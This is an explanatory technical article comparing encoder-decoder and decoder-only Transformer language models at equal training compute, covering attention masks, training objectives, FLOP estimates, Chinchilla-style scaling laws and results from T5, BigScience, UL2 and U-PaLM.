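# Encoder-decoder and decoder-only language models compared at equal training compute

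## The two architectures, their training objectives and how compute is matched

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Almost all large language models are Transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for machine translation. The original Transformer was an encoder-decoder model, in which one stack of layers, the encoder, processes the input and another, the decoder, generates the output using the encoder's results. A decoder-only model has a single stack that processes input and output as one sequence. Google's T5 is an encoder-decoder model, while Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OpenAI's GPT models are decoder-only.

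Decoder-only models became dominant in the early 2020s. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute this mostly to the success of GPT rather than to any demonstrated failing of encoder-decoder models. The shift therefore does not show which design predicts text better for the same training compute, or whether the answer changes as compute budgets grow. Comparing the two is difficult because researchers usually train them on different prediction tasks, so a difference in results may come from the architecture or from the task. An encoder-decoder model also cannot match a decoder-only model in size, training data and compute at the same time.

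### Attention in the two architectures

A Transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately, and an attention step, which moves information between tokens. In simplified form, attention replaces the vector at position i with a weighted average of the vectors x_j at the positions that position i can attend to: y_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j. The model computes the weights w_ij from the vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

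Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. A model that assigns the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both.

The designs differ in their masks, which force some of the weights w_ij to zero. Under causal attention, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Under bidirectional attention, it can attend to tokens on both sides. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5, illustrates its training tasks with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." The ten words and the full stop are each one token in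 T5's vocabulary, so the sentence has eleven tokens. Suppose the first four are the input and the other seven are the output. In the grids below, each row is an attending token, and the columns are the eleven tokens in order. A dash marks a token that the row's token cannot attend to.

```
          Decoder-only,          Decoder-only,          Encoder-decoder
          causal                 bidirectional prefix
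Thank     x - - - - - - - - - -  x x x x - - - - - - -  e e e e - - - - - - -
you       x x - - - - - - - - -  x x x x - - - - - - -  e e e e - - - - - - -
for       x x x - - - - - - - -  x x x x - - - - - - -  e e e e - - - - - - -
inviting  x x x x - - - - - - -  x x x x - - - - - - -  e e e e - - - - - - -
me        x x x x x - - - - - -  x x x x x - - - - - -  c c c c d - - - - - -
to        x x x x x x - - - - -  x x x x x x - - - - -  c c c c d d - - - - -
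your      x x x x x x x - - - -  x x x x x x x - - - -  c c c c d d d - - - -
party     x x x x x x x x - - -  x x x x x x x x - - -  c c c c d d d d - - -
last      x x x x x x x x x - -  x x x x x x x x x - -  c c c c d d d d d - -
week      x x x x x x x x x x -  x x x x x x x x x x -  c c c c d d d d d d -
.         x x x x x x x x x x x  x x x x x x x x x x x  c c c c d d d d d d d
```

The letters in the right-hand grid mark the three kinds of attention in an encoder-decoder model. Encoder tokens attend to one another in both directions (e). Each decoder token attends to itself and earlier decoder tokens (d) and, through cross-attention, to all of the encoder's output (c). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows the same pattern as a square, a triangle and a rectangle.

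The middle grid shows a decoder-only model that attends to a prefix bidirectionally. It has the same shape as the encoder-decoder's grid, so both designs give each token access to the same text. However, the prefix model uses the same parameters for input and output, while the encoder-decoder has a separate set for each. Output tokens in the prefix model also attend to the input's representation at the same layer, whereas every decoder layer in an encoder-decoder attends to the encoder's final output. Comparing these two designs therefore isolates the effect of the second stack, and comparing the two decoder-only designs isolates the effect of bidirectional attention to the prefix. Many studies compare only the designs in the left and right grids, which combines the two effects.

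With a causal mask, the vector for "Thank" can never reflect the later word "inviting", even when the whole input is available before the model has to write anything. The T5 paper argues that this unnecessarily limits how well the model can represent its input. Bidirectional reading removes this limit, but the model cannot learn to predict the tokens it reads this way by ordinary left-to-right prediction during that pass. If "Thank" can attend to "you", for example, its vector is useless for practising the prediction of "you", because the answer is already visible.

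### Four training objectives on one sentence

The drawback is that not every raw token is a scored token. A raw token is any training token the model processes, and a scored token is one whose prediction enters the loss. The table shows the example sentence under the four common objectives, with (A), (B) and (C) standing for T5's special placeholder tokens.

| Objective | The model reads | The model predicts | Raw tokens | Scored tokens |
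|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal language modelling | The whole sentence, left to right | Every token from those before it | 11 | 11 |
| Prefix language modelling | Thank you for inviting | me to your party last week . | 11 | 7 |
| Span corruption | Thank you (A) me to your party (B) week . | (A) for inviting (B) last (C) | 11 | 3, plus 3 placeholders |
| Masked language modelling | Thank you (mask) (mask) me to your party (mask) week . | for, inviting, last | 11 | 3 |

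Causal language modelling factors the probability of a text into next-token predictions, p(x_1, …, x_T) = Π p(x_t | x_<t), where x_<t means all tokens before position t. A marker at the start gives the model an input for predicting the first token, "Thank". One pass over eleven tokens yields eleven predictions, which can all be scored in parallel because the causal mask prevents the model from using the token it is predicting or any later ones.

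Prefix language modelling uses the same product of next-token probabilities, but only over the tokens after the prefix. The share of tokens left unscored depends on where each passage is split. Zhang and colleagues trained their encoder-decoder models on 2,048-token passages split in the middle, so 1.6 trillion raw tokens gave 0.8 trillion scored ones.

Span corruption removes short stretches of text and leaves one placeholder for each. The decoder then writes out the missing pieces, each after its placeholder. T5 removes 15 percent of tokens, so a 500-token passage loses 75, which might be split into 25 gaps averaging three tokens each. The encoder then receives the other 425 tokens plus 25 placeholders, and the decoder writes 101 tokens, of which 75 are text. T5 uses short targets to reduce the decoder's computation.

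Masked language modelling, the objective of Google's BERT, hides individual tokens, about 15 percent of them as in span corruption, and an encoder restores each one in place. Two missing words in a row leave two masks, so the input shows how long the gap is, which a single span-corruption placeholder does not. When the T5 researchers adapted this objective to an encoder-decoder, they had the decoder write out the whole original sentence. For an eleven-token sentence, that version scores all eleven tokens, though predicting eight of them is mostly copying. The number of scored tokens is therefore a poor measure of learning unless one also considers what the model had to predict.

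One of the main disagreements in this literature is how much the unscored tokens matter. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse scoring gives encoder-decoder models too little training signal, because at 15 percent corruption the model processes a whole passage but gets feedback on only a small part of it. Unscored tokens still contribute, however, by supplying context for the scored predictions, and the error signal from those predictions flows back through cross-attention into the encoder's parameters. Predicting tokens from the text on both sides may also teach the model something that next-token prediction does not. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

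Losses from different training objectives are not comparable. Guessing "last" is easier from "to your party … week" than from "to your party", so a lower span-corruption loss need not mean a better model. A fair study has to give both models the same test. Zhang and colleagues give each model the first 1,024 tokens of a passage and measure its perplexity on the next 1,024. Alexander and colleagues first briefly train all their models further on prefix language modelling, so that they have all been trained on the test format.

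### Counting training compute

The usual measure of cost is training FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, popularised a rule for estimating it:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the model performs 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6ND operations. For Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

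The 6ND rule leaves out the compute attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. The omission is small for ordinary decoder-only models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted operations exactly in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, and got totals between 1 percent below and 10 percent above 6ND for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The error doesn't cancel when the models being compared use different kinds of attention. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, found that on 2,048-token passages these comparisons take up 17 percent of training FLOPs in a 19-million-parameter model with causal attention, and 29 percent with fully bidirectional attention. At 2.1 billion parameters, the shares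 fall to 5 and 10 percent. A study that uses 6ND for both would underestimate the bidirectional model's compute relative to the causal model's, especially at small sizes.

For a model with two stacks the rule fails outright. It assumes that every token passes through every parameter. In an encoder-decoder, input tokens go through the encoder and output tokens through the decoder, so a better estimate is

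C ≈ 6(N_enc × D_in + N_dec × D_out)

with one product for each stack. The count that Alexander and colleagues give for their own encoder-decoder, which has two-thirds of its layers in the encoder, shows how far off the simple rule can be. Take K layers in total, each of width d. Apart from the attention comparisons, an input token costs 52Kd² FLOPs and an output token 28Kd². (The input figure includes a little work inside the decoder, where cross-attention has to process the encoder's output.) This network has about 13.3Kd² parameters outside its vocabulary tables, so 6N comes to 80Kd². That is the sum of the two real costs, and the rule would apply it to every token.

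In the simplest case, an encoder and a decoder of equal size each process half of every passage. Then C ≈ 6(N/2 × D/2 + N/2 × D/2) = 3ND, half of what a decoder-only model with the same number of parameters would need. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* similarly notes that an encoder-decoder with 12 layers in each stack has about as many parameters as a 24-layer decoder-only model but takes about as much compute to run as a 12-layer one. The paper reports nearly identical times per training step for the encoder-decoder and the 12-layer model. The parameter counts match only approximately because cross-attention adds parameters, about 10 percent of the total at the sizes tested.

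"Equal" can therefore mean several things. The table compares a decoder-only model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, with three encoder-decoder models that could each be considered its equal. It assumes that the encoder and decoder are the same size, that training uses prefix language modelling with each sequence split in the middle, and that cross-attention adds no compute.

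| Model | Parameters | Raw tokens | Scored tokens | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, causal | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Encoder-decoder, same size and text | 1 billion | 20 billion | 10 billion | 0.6 × 10^20 |
| Encoder-decoder, same text and compute | 2 billion | 20 billion | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Encoder-decoder, same size and compute | 1 billion | 40 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 |

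The fair way to match the two architectures depends on which resource is limited. Doubling the parameters gives the encoder-decoder an unfair advantage when memory is limited, as does doubling the raw tokens when fresh text is limited. Results that look contradictory sometimes come from models matched in different ways.

### The Chinchilla formula and isoFLOP curves

One way around the choice is to fix only the compute and let each design use whatever combination of size and data suits it best. That requires knowing how loss depends on both. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 decoder-only models and described their losses with the formula

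L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. A and B set the size of each penalty, and α and β set how quickly it falls. For causal language modelling, D is unambiguous because every raw token is also a scored token. With a prefix or span corruption, a researcher has to say whether D counts raw tokens or scored tokens. Halving every value of D changes the fitted B but not β.

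With compute held at C = 6ND, more parameters mean fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where a small shift from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute.

An isoFLOP study finds the best model size by experiment, without assuming the formula. The researchers choose a compute budget and train models of several sizes, each on just enough tokens to use up the budget. They plot final loss against the logarithm of model size and fit a parabola, whose lowest point gives the best size. They then repeat this at other budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. The lowest points trace the compute-optimal frontier, which is the lowest loss that a family of models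 reaches at each budget.

A compute budget of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs is enough to train a model with 250 million parameters on 80 billion tokens, one with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, or one with 4 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens. With the corrected constants given below, the formula predicts losses of 2.61, 2.53 and 2.63, respectively. The curve has a minimum because the smallest model has too few parameters to make use of its data, and the largest is trained on too little text.

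Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from the valleys that model size and data should grow in nearly equal proportion, with exponents of 0.49 and 0.51. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on over four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

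Later work has corrected parts of this. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 |

The original fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, and the published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone distorts the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. For Chinchilla's own size and data, the old constants give 0.029 and 0.041 for the two sides of the optimality condition, which would mean that the model should have been trained on more text. They imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. With the new constants, both sides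 are 0.028 and the recommendation is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the isoFLOP result.

The correction to the scaling exponent is more worrying for comparisons between architectures. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that the best model size grows with training compute C roughly as C^0.88, far from the later estimate of C^0.5. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result on a dataset of web text, with an exponent of 0.86, and then removed its causes one by one. Counting the compute used by the final layer, which turns vectors into token probabilities, lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the later decay of the learning rate to each run made little difference (0.57), although Hoffmann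 and colleagues had suspected that this was the main cause. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size gave 0.52, and 0.50 on another dataset.

All of that movement occurred within one architecture and one objective. The warm-up and tuning changes also lowered the loss of small models much more than that of large ones, which changes the slope of the loss curve. A modest difference in slope between an encoder-decoder and a decoder-only model therefore means little unless the researchers tuned both with equal care at every size.

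Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that a parabola fitted to an isoFLOP curve misplaces the minimum whenever α and β differ, even on noise-free data, because the real curve is lopsided. The error grows with the range of model sizes in the study. With the original Chinchilla constants, it is 0.3 percent when the sizes run from half to twice the optimum, and 4.1 percent when they run from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. The error can be larger in real studies, because their sizes are often not centred on the optimum. In the isoFLOP data for Meta's Llama 3, they found that the method overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60 percent at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model.

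This probably matters less for comparing architectures than for planning a training run. A comparison depends mainly on the lowest loss each architecture can reach, and loss changes little near that minimum. The 60 percent error for Llama 3 is equivalent to wasting only 6.5 percent of the compute.

### The compute multiple and the loss gap

We can measure the distance between the two families' frontiers in two ways. The loss gap is the vertical distance, or the difference in loss at the same compute. The compute multiple is the horizontal distance, or how many times as much compute one family needs as the other to reach the same loss. If family X reaches a loss L with compute C_X(L) and family Y with C_Y(L), the multiple is C_X(L)/C_Y(L). The multiple is most reliable at a loss that both families have actually reached. When Wang and colleagues extended a fitted curve beyond its data, their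 multiples shifted by up to 22 percent.

The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same data. Suppose that decoder-only models follow a power law, L = aC^(−γ), where γ is the scaling exponent and a the coefficient, and that encoder-decoder models always need k times the compute. An encoder-decoder with compute C then performs like a decoder-only model with compute C/k:

L = a(C/k)^(−γ) = k^γ × aC^(−γ)

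On logarithmic axes these are parallel lines. The encoder-decoder's loss is always higher by the factor k^γ, and the gap is

(k^γ − 1) × aC^(−γ)

which shrinks as C grows, although neither family has gained on the other. Take a = 40 and γ = 0.06, close to what Wang and colleagues fitted for causal models (40.95 and 0.0618), and a multiple of 2. At 10^20 FLOPs the losses are 2.52 and 2.63, a gap of about 0.11. At 10^24 FLOPs they are 1.45 and 1.51, a gap of about 0.06. A plot of the losses would show the curves drawing together, but a laboratory that chose the encoder-decoder would still be paying double.

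The effect is stronger if the curve levels off at a floor, as it does in the Chinchilla formula. Only the loss above the floor, E, then follows a power law, and with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues it falls as C^(−0.18). The same multiple of 2 gives a loss gap of about 0.10 at 10^20 FLOPs and 0.02 at 10^24. Most studies cover a narrow range of budgets, which makes it hard to tell whether the curve has a floor. Wang and colleagues fitted pure power laws up to 10^20 FLOPs and then trained three kinds of model at three times that budget. All three did about 1.1 percent worse than predicted, which suggests that a floor exists and that their data could not determine its value.

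Conversely, a constant loss gap means that the weaker family is falling behind. Under the pure power law above, if the gap stayed at its 10^20 value up to 10^24 FLOPs, the multiple would grow from 2 to more than 3. In terms of training budget, an encoder-decoder catches up only if its multiple falls towards 1, and overtakes only if the multiple drops below 1.

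## T5, the BigScience comparison and UL2: matched tests from 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at Google and at BigScience, a year-long open research workshop, ran the main controlled comparisons of the two architectures. To match training compute, they gave the encoder-decoder about twice as many parameters. They trained at only one or two compute budgets, so their results cannot show whether a gap grows or shrinks with compute, and they scored the models mostly on language tasks. The comparisons are still useful because they trained each architecture with different objectives, so some pairs of models differ only in architecture or only in objective.

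### T5's test of five designs

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* bases its comparison on a 12-layer stack with P parameters, about 110 million. An encoder-decoder with two such stacks has 2P parameters but takes about as much compute to train as a decoder-only model with P, because each token passes through only one of the stacks. This is true however a passage is split into input and output.

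The researchers trained five designs on about 34 billion tokens of web text, once with span corruption and once with language modelling. They then fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark. "Language modelling" here means predicting every token for the causal decoder, and predicting the rest of a passage from a prefix for the other four designs. Each cell below gives the score for span corruption first and language modelling second. M is the compute of a decoder-only model with P parameters.

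| Design | Parameters | Compute | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | Summaries | German | French | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, 12 + 12 layers | 2P | M | 83.3 / 79.6 | 71.4 / 64.3 | 80.9 / 76.0 | 19.2 / 18.6 | 27.0 / 26.3 | 39.8 / 39.2 | 27.7 / 26.9 |
| Same, both stacks sharing parameters | P | M | 82.8 / 79.6 | 70.7 / 63.5 | 80.6 / 76.4 | 18.8 / 18.1 | 26.7 / 26.6 | 39.0 / 39.2 | 27.5 / 27.1 |
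| Encoder-decoder, 6 + 6 layers | P | M/2 | 80.9 / 78.7 | 68.4 / 64.1 | 77.6 / 75.3 | 19.0 / 18.3 | 26.4 / 26.1 | 38.4 / 38.4 | 27.0 / 26.9 |
| Decoder-only, causal | P | M | 74.7 / 73.8 | 55.0 / 56.5 | 61.1 / 53.8 | 17.9 / 17.5 | 25.1 / 25.2 | 35.3 / 34.3 | 25.9 / 25.4 |
| Decoder-only, bidirectional prefix | P | M | 81.8 / 79.7 | 68.1 / 64.9 | 78.9 / 76.9 | 18.6 / 17.8 | 26.4 / 26.3 | 38.0 / 37.5 | 27.4 / 26.8 |

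GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD consists of questions about passages of text. The last four columns cover news summaries and translation from English. To measure noise, the team trained the standard encoder-decoder ten times. The standard deviation was 0.2 points on GLUE, 0.4 on SuperGLUE, 0.3 on SQuAD and about 0.1 in the last four columns.

The standard encoder-decoder with span corruption scores best in every column. The causal decoder scores poorly, mostly because of its mask. With span corruption, letting it read the input bidirectionally raises its SQuAD score from 61.1 to 78.9, and adding a separate encoder raises it by only 1.9 points more. With language modelling, the prefix decoder does at least as well as the encoder-decoder on GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD with half the parameters, but the encoder-decoder is still better at summarization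 and translation into French.

The choice of objective also matters, as span corruption beats prefix language modelling by 3.7 points on GLUE and 7.1 on SuperGLUE for the standard encoder-decoder, although it computes the loss on far fewer tokens. Every score in the table comes from a model fine-tuned on the task being tested, but by 2022 researchers were more interested in how well a model handles tasks it has not seen in training.

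### BigScience: the ranking reverses after multitask fine-tuning

To help BigScience choose a design for a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained six models in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They trained a causal decoder, a prefix decoder and an encoder-decoder with each of two objectives. The decoder-only models had 24 layers and 4.8 billion parameters, and the encoder-decoders had 48 layers and 11 billion. Each model processed 168 billion raw tokens, or about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOPs for a decoder-only model by the 6ND rule. The encoder-decoders used about 10 percent more compute because of cross-attention.

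The team matched raw tokens rather than scored ones because it counted sparse scoring as a drawback of the objective itself. Causal language modelling scored all 168 billion tokens, prefix language modelling about 84 billion, and span corruption about 31 billion, including placeholders.

After pretraining, each model went through multitask fine-tuning, an early form of instruction tuning, on 13 billion tokens of varied tasks written as natural-language prompts. The researchers tested the models before and after this stage, without giving them any worked examples. One test suite, T0-Eval, has 11 datasets with several wordings of each prompt. The other, EleutherAI's evaluation harness, has about 30 datasets with one prompt each. Random guessing scores about 42 percent on T0-Eval and 33 percent on the harness.

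| Design | Pretraining objective | Harness, before | T0-Eval, before | Harness, after | T0-Eval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | Causal language modelling | 44.2 | 42.4 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Prefix decoder | Prefix language modelling | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Prefix language modelling | 39.9 | 41.7 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Causal decoder | Span corruption | – | – | 47.1 | 50.3 |
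| Prefix decoder | Span corruption | – | – | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption | – | – | 51.3 | 60.6 |

The dashes appear because models trained only with span corruption can hardly follow a prompt. Halfway through pretraining, they scored between 34.6 and 37.8 on the harness, not far above chance.

Before fine-tuning, the causal decoder leads, though the evidence comes almost entirely from the harness because no model scored much above chance on T0-Eval. After fine-tuning, the encoder-decoder pretrained with span corruption ranks first on both suites, by a wide margin on T0-Eval and a negligible one on the harness. Wang and colleagues attribute the decoders' better results on the harness to its choice of tasks, especially a word-prediction test called LAMBADA, rather than to the wording of its prompts.

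This reversal depends on the objective, though people often cite it as a win for encoder-decoders. The encoder-decoder trained with prefix language modelling finished last on both suites even after fine-tuning. A prefix decoder with the same objective and less than half the parameters beat it by 4.7 and 8.2 points. This fits poorly with T5's results, where a second stack did little harm under that objective. It also fits poorly with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose encoder-decoders used the same objective and roughly matched decoder-only models after instruction tuning. Poor training settings for that one combination could explain the low scores. A bad final checkpoint does not, because the model was already last at 84 billion tokens.

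The choice of test suite also affects how efficient the encoder-decoder looks. After 42 billion tokens of span corruption, plus fine-tuning, it scored 53.7 on T0-Eval, higher than the causal decoder after 168 billion tokens of language modelling. On the harness, the same early checkpoint scored 45.4 against the causal decoder's 50.4.

### Converting one kind of model into another

So the model that did best when prompted straight after pretraining was a poor starting point for multitask fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues looked for a way to get both kinds of model with little extra compute. Converting between the two decoder-only designs is simple, because training can continue from the same parameters with a different mask and objective.

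The BigScience researchers first took a prefix decoder trained on 168 billion tokens of span corruption and continued training it as a causal language model. It needed 105 billion more tokens to reach the loss that a causal model trained from scratch reaches after 168 billion, a speed-up of 1.6 times. The speed-up was larger in the other direction, where a finished causal model learned span corruption with a bidirectional prefix 3.3 times as fast as a new model did. A laboratory could therefore train both models with about 1.3 times the compute needed for one.

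The researchers then checked whether the converted model did better only because it had trained for longer. They trained three models on 219 billion tokens each before the usual fine-tuning. The converted model, which spent its last 51 billion tokens on span corruption, scored 54.9 on T0-Eval. A model that stayed causal throughout scored 52.1, and one that switched to a bidirectional prefix only for fine-tuning scored 52.0. On this suite, changing the mask alone made almost no difference, and the gain came from the extra phase of span corruption. On the harness, the converted model and the one with only a late change of mask tied at 52.3, a point above the causal model. All three scored well below the encoder-decoder's 60.6 on T0-Eval.

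The team tried to convert an encoder-decoder into a causal language model by giving the encoder an empty input and training the decoder to predict the next token. It did worse than a model trained from scratch, and they stopped the run. The decoder had presumably come to rely on cross-attention. Starting with a causal decoder therefore left more ways to adapt the model later.

### UL2 and U-PaLM: mixing the objectives

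If the best objective depends on how people will use a model, one response is to train on several objectives at once. *UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) mixes seven versions of one task, in which the model writes out the part removed from a passage.

| Type | Average length of each removed span | Share of text removed | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 3 or 8 tokens | 15% | 2 |
| Sequential | One span at the end of the passage | 25% | 1 |
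| Extreme | 3, 8 or 64 tokens | 50% | 3 |
| Extreme | 64 tokens | 15% | 1 |

The regular type is T5's span corruption, and the sequential type is prefix language modelling. The extreme type lies between them, with long gaps or many gaps. All seven versions get roughly equal weight, and a special token at the start of each passage marks the type. Users can put the same token in a prompt to steer the model towards one mode. The sequential type was important for generating text. In one version of the mixture, dropping it cut the one-example summarisation score from 11.5 to 7.3.

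The researchers compared decoder-only models of 167 million parameters with encoder-decoders of 335 million, training each on about 32 billion tokens. Every decoder-only model except the causal baseline read its input bidirectionally. "One example" in the table means the model got one worked example in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

| Design | Objective | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned | Summaries, fine-tuned | SuperGLUE, one example | Summaries, one example | Loss on web text |
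|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Causal language modelling | 62.2 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 1.2 | 2.35 |
| Decoder-only | Prefix language modelling | 62.4 | 28.2 | 42.5 | 1.1 | 2.54 |
| Decoder-only | Span corruption | 67.7 | 29.1 | 38.5 | 1.2 | 3.62 |
| Decoder-only | UL2 mixture | 65.5 | 28.9 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 2.34 |
| Encoder-decoder | Prefix language modelling | 69.3 | 32.0 | 38.2 | 6.5 | 2.42 |
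| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption | 72.0 | 31.1 | 38.5 | 7.5 | 7.23 |
| Encoder-decoder | UL2 mixture | 73.1 | 31.9 | 41.3 | 11.5 | 2.55 |

Tay and colleagues conclude that the objective may matter more than the architecture, which they treat mainly as a choice between kinds of efficiency. Their table supports this only for prompted use, because after fine-tuning the weakest encoder-decoder beats the strongest decoder-only model on both tasks. The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 43.6 percent for the UL2 encoder-decoder over a T5-style one, comes mostly from one-example tasks and the loss column. On the four fine-tuned benchmarks, the gains are 0.4 to 2.6 percent.

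The last column is the most direct evidence on whether next-token prediction learns more from each training token. With prefix language modelling held fixed, adding a second stack lowers the loss from 2.54 to 2.42. The causal model reaches a lower loss, 2.35, with half the parameters. At this budget, switching to causal language modelling helped more than adding a second stack. This comparison is rough because predicting a whole passage is a slightly different task from continuing a prefix, and the causal model also has a different mask.

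The team repeated the test on half a trillion tokens, using a causal decoder of about 0.5 billion parameters and encoder-decoders of about 1 billion. After fine-tuning, the causal model scored 62.3 on SuperGLUE, the T5-style model 84.7 and UL2 83.3. The causal score is suspicious because it barely rose from 62.2 in the earlier test, even though the model was three times as large and trained on about fifteen times as much text. This suggests a problem with the fine-tuning rather than a limit of the architecture.

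The UL2 team chose an encoder-decoder for its largest model, which had 20 billion parameters. Later in 2022, in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues applied a simpler mixture of UL2's training objectives to PaLM, Google's causal decoder with 540 billion parameters. They continued training PaLM with a bidirectional prefix, using prefix language modelling for half of the mixture and regular and extreme span corruption for a quarter each. This took about 1.3 billion tokens from PaLM's existing data and added 0.16 percent to the compute.

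The result, U-PaLM, beat PaLM on 21 of 26 language tasks. The researchers also applied the treatment to earlier checkpoints. One trained with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOPs then matched the average score of the final PaLM, which used about 2.5 × 10^24. That is a compute multiple of 2.35, measured on task scores rather than loss. The paper's more cautious figure is a saving of about half, or 4.4 million hours on Google's TPU chips.

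The score gains behind that multiple were modest. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, U-PaLM reached 70.7 percent against PaLM's 69.3. When scores rise slowly with compute, a small gain corresponds to a large saving in compute. The 540-billion-parameter curve is also based on only three checkpoints, and the 8-billion-parameter model's advantage narrowed towards the end of training. The researchers compared U-PaLM with ordinary PaLM checkpoints, so some of the benefit could come from the low learning rate of the extra phase rather than from the new objectives. U-PaLM has one stack, so the result doesn't support using a separate encoder. If anything, it weakens the case for one, because a causal model could gain some of the benefits of other objectives at the end of training.

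### Is it fair to double the parameters?

Zhang and colleagues call the comparison between an encoder-decoder with 2P parameters and a decoder-only model with P "arguably unfair". The encoder-decoder needs twice the memory and has more room to store what it learns. Tay and colleagues concede that the match may slightly favour encoder-decoders because each token uses only part of the network, which is a form of sparsity.

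The T5 researchers anticipated the objection about parameter count and included two encoder-decoders with about P parameters in their table. The first shares parameters between the encoder and decoder and needs the same compute, M, as the prefix decoder. With span corruption, it still scores 1.0 point higher than the prefix decoder on GLUE, 2.6 on SuperGLUE and 1.7 on SQuAD. The count of P ignores cross-attention, so the shared model is somewhat larger, but it is nowhere near twice the size. The second model halves the depth of each stack and uses half the compute, yet it roughly matches the prefix decoder, scoring slightly lower on GLUE and SQuAD and slightly higher on summaries and French. So at this small scale, after span corruption and fine-tuning, the encoder-decoder's advantage over a decoder-only model did not depend on doubling the parameters.

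Wang and colleagues ran no such control, so extra capacity could explain part of the 5.4-point lead over the prefix decoder on T0-Eval. Capacity alone cannot explain their results, since the other 11-billion-parameter model came last. Under the Chinchilla formula, with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, going from 4.8 to 11 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by about 0.05 nats, if every parameter counts in full. Halving the scored tokens from 168 to 84 billion raises it by about the same amount. On this crude estimate, the extra parameters roughly make up for the tokens that prefix language modelling leaves unscored.

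The main defence of the convention is that laboratories pay for training compute, and the models use equal amounts of it. This is reasonable where memory is plentiful. But decoder-only models can be sparse too. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, so it also has more parameters than it uses on any one token. None of these studies trained a sparse decoder-only model with the same compute and parameter count as the encoder-decoder. That comparison would better test whether a separate encoder is a good use of the extra memory.

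### Why decoder-only models won in practice

*BLOOM* (2022), the paper describing BigScience's large model, says the project chose a causal decoder because this design performed best immediately after pretraining and was easy to convert later. It also notes that every leading model above 100 billion parameters already used this design.

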